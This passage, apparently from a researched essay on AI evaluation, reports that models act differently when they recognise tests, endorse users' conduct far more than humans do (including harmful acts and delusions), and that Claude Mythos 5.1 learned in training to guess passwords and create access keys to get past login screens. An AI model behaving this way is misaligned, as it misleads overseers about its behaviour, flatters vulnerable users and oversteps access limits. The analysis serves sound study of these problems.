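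Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of internal activity suggested that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness makes the models look better or worse, or by how much. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported only modest effects on behaviour so far. This problem weakens the case for a downward trend but does not overturn it, and it makes audits by outsiders through the ordinary interface especially valuable.

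There is less sign of progress in personal matters. The Stanford team gave 11 models real requests for advice and compared their replies with human ones. Humans endorsed the user's conduct 39% of the time and the models about 88%, a difference of 49 percentage points. Some English-language reports said the models did so "49% more often", which would put them at only 58%. Lee argues that the figure is in percentage points. The result for a Llama model supports this reading, as it endorsed users 94% of the time, 55 points above the human figure.

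Frequent endorsement is not always wrong, so the team also tested the models on about 2,000 Reddit posts where most commenters thought the poster was at fault. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also justified the user's conduct in 47% of cases involving harmful or illegal behaviour. These figures compare models with people at one time, so they do not show whether the problem is shrinking. Hall and Hart found that a default chatbot had much the same effects as one built to validate users, which is a reason to doubt that newer models have solved the problem.

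This behaviour seems fairly easy to change on request. Lee reports a simulation from Georgia Tech in which an instruction not to simply agree led to 73.8% fewer replies that went along with delusions. The models could already give the better replies, so their default behaviour was not simply due to a lack of ability. But someone experiencing a delusion is unlikely to add that instruction.

Any of these measurements can also go out of date quickly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that behaviour reversed completely between two tests of the same API endpoint (the address through which programs reach a model) two months apart. Unless a company says what changed, researchers can't tell whether a new result reflects better training, different instructions or another model behind the same name.

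### Two lessons in one model

The version of GPT-4o that flattered people mostly did well on OpenAI's tests, which covered mathematics, coding and general usefulness. A model can therefore keep or improve its skill at many tasks while becoming more responsive to a cue for approval.

Claude Mythos 5.1 is a more detailed example, although the rewards here came from automated graders rather than people. During its training, Anthropic found that some computer tasks opened on a login screen but gave the model no password. The tasks rewarded it for guessing common passwords and, in extreme cases, for creating new access keys. On a separate set of tasks, Mythos 5.1 tried to guess the login every time, and in about 20% of attempts it did something more serious. A wider review found that around half of the computer-use environments encouraged or allowed such shortcuts. Yet Anthropic also measured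 some of the model's largest gains in ability in computer use. The same stage of training could well have taught it both to use a computer better and to get past obstacles in ways nobody wanted.

Even with access to the training data, Anthropic could not tell from this test alone whether the latest run had taught the habit, because all of its released models also guessed every time. The model's reasoning about how it will be graded presents a similar difficulty. At the start of reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 already mentioned a grader in more than half of the longer programming tasks, although the prompt did not, and the rate stayed fairly constant. Reinforcement learning therefore did not create most of this tendency. Anthropic thinks the model was not exploiting the grader in most of these cases. By the end of training on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the model mentioned a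 grader only about 5% of the time.

For sycophancy, outsiders have even less evidence. Shapira and colleagues note that most evidence of its growth under RLHF is observational and does not separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the method that optimises it. Their theorem shows how training can amplify agreement that is already present, and OpenAI's remark about a signal that had limited sycophancy suggests this kind of amplification. But the thumbs data could also have taught GPT-4o new ways to please users, and the old version's better behaviour is consistent with both explanations. The comparison of Llama 3.1 with Llama 3.3 had the same weakness.

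To find the cause, OpenAI would have to retrain the April model without the thumbs data, keep everything else the same, and measure both sycophancy and correctness. It would need to repeat this for the other changes and for combinations of them, because it suspects that the changes caused the sycophancy together. OpenAI normally tests changes separately before combining them, but its two accounts include no sycophancy results for the individual changes.
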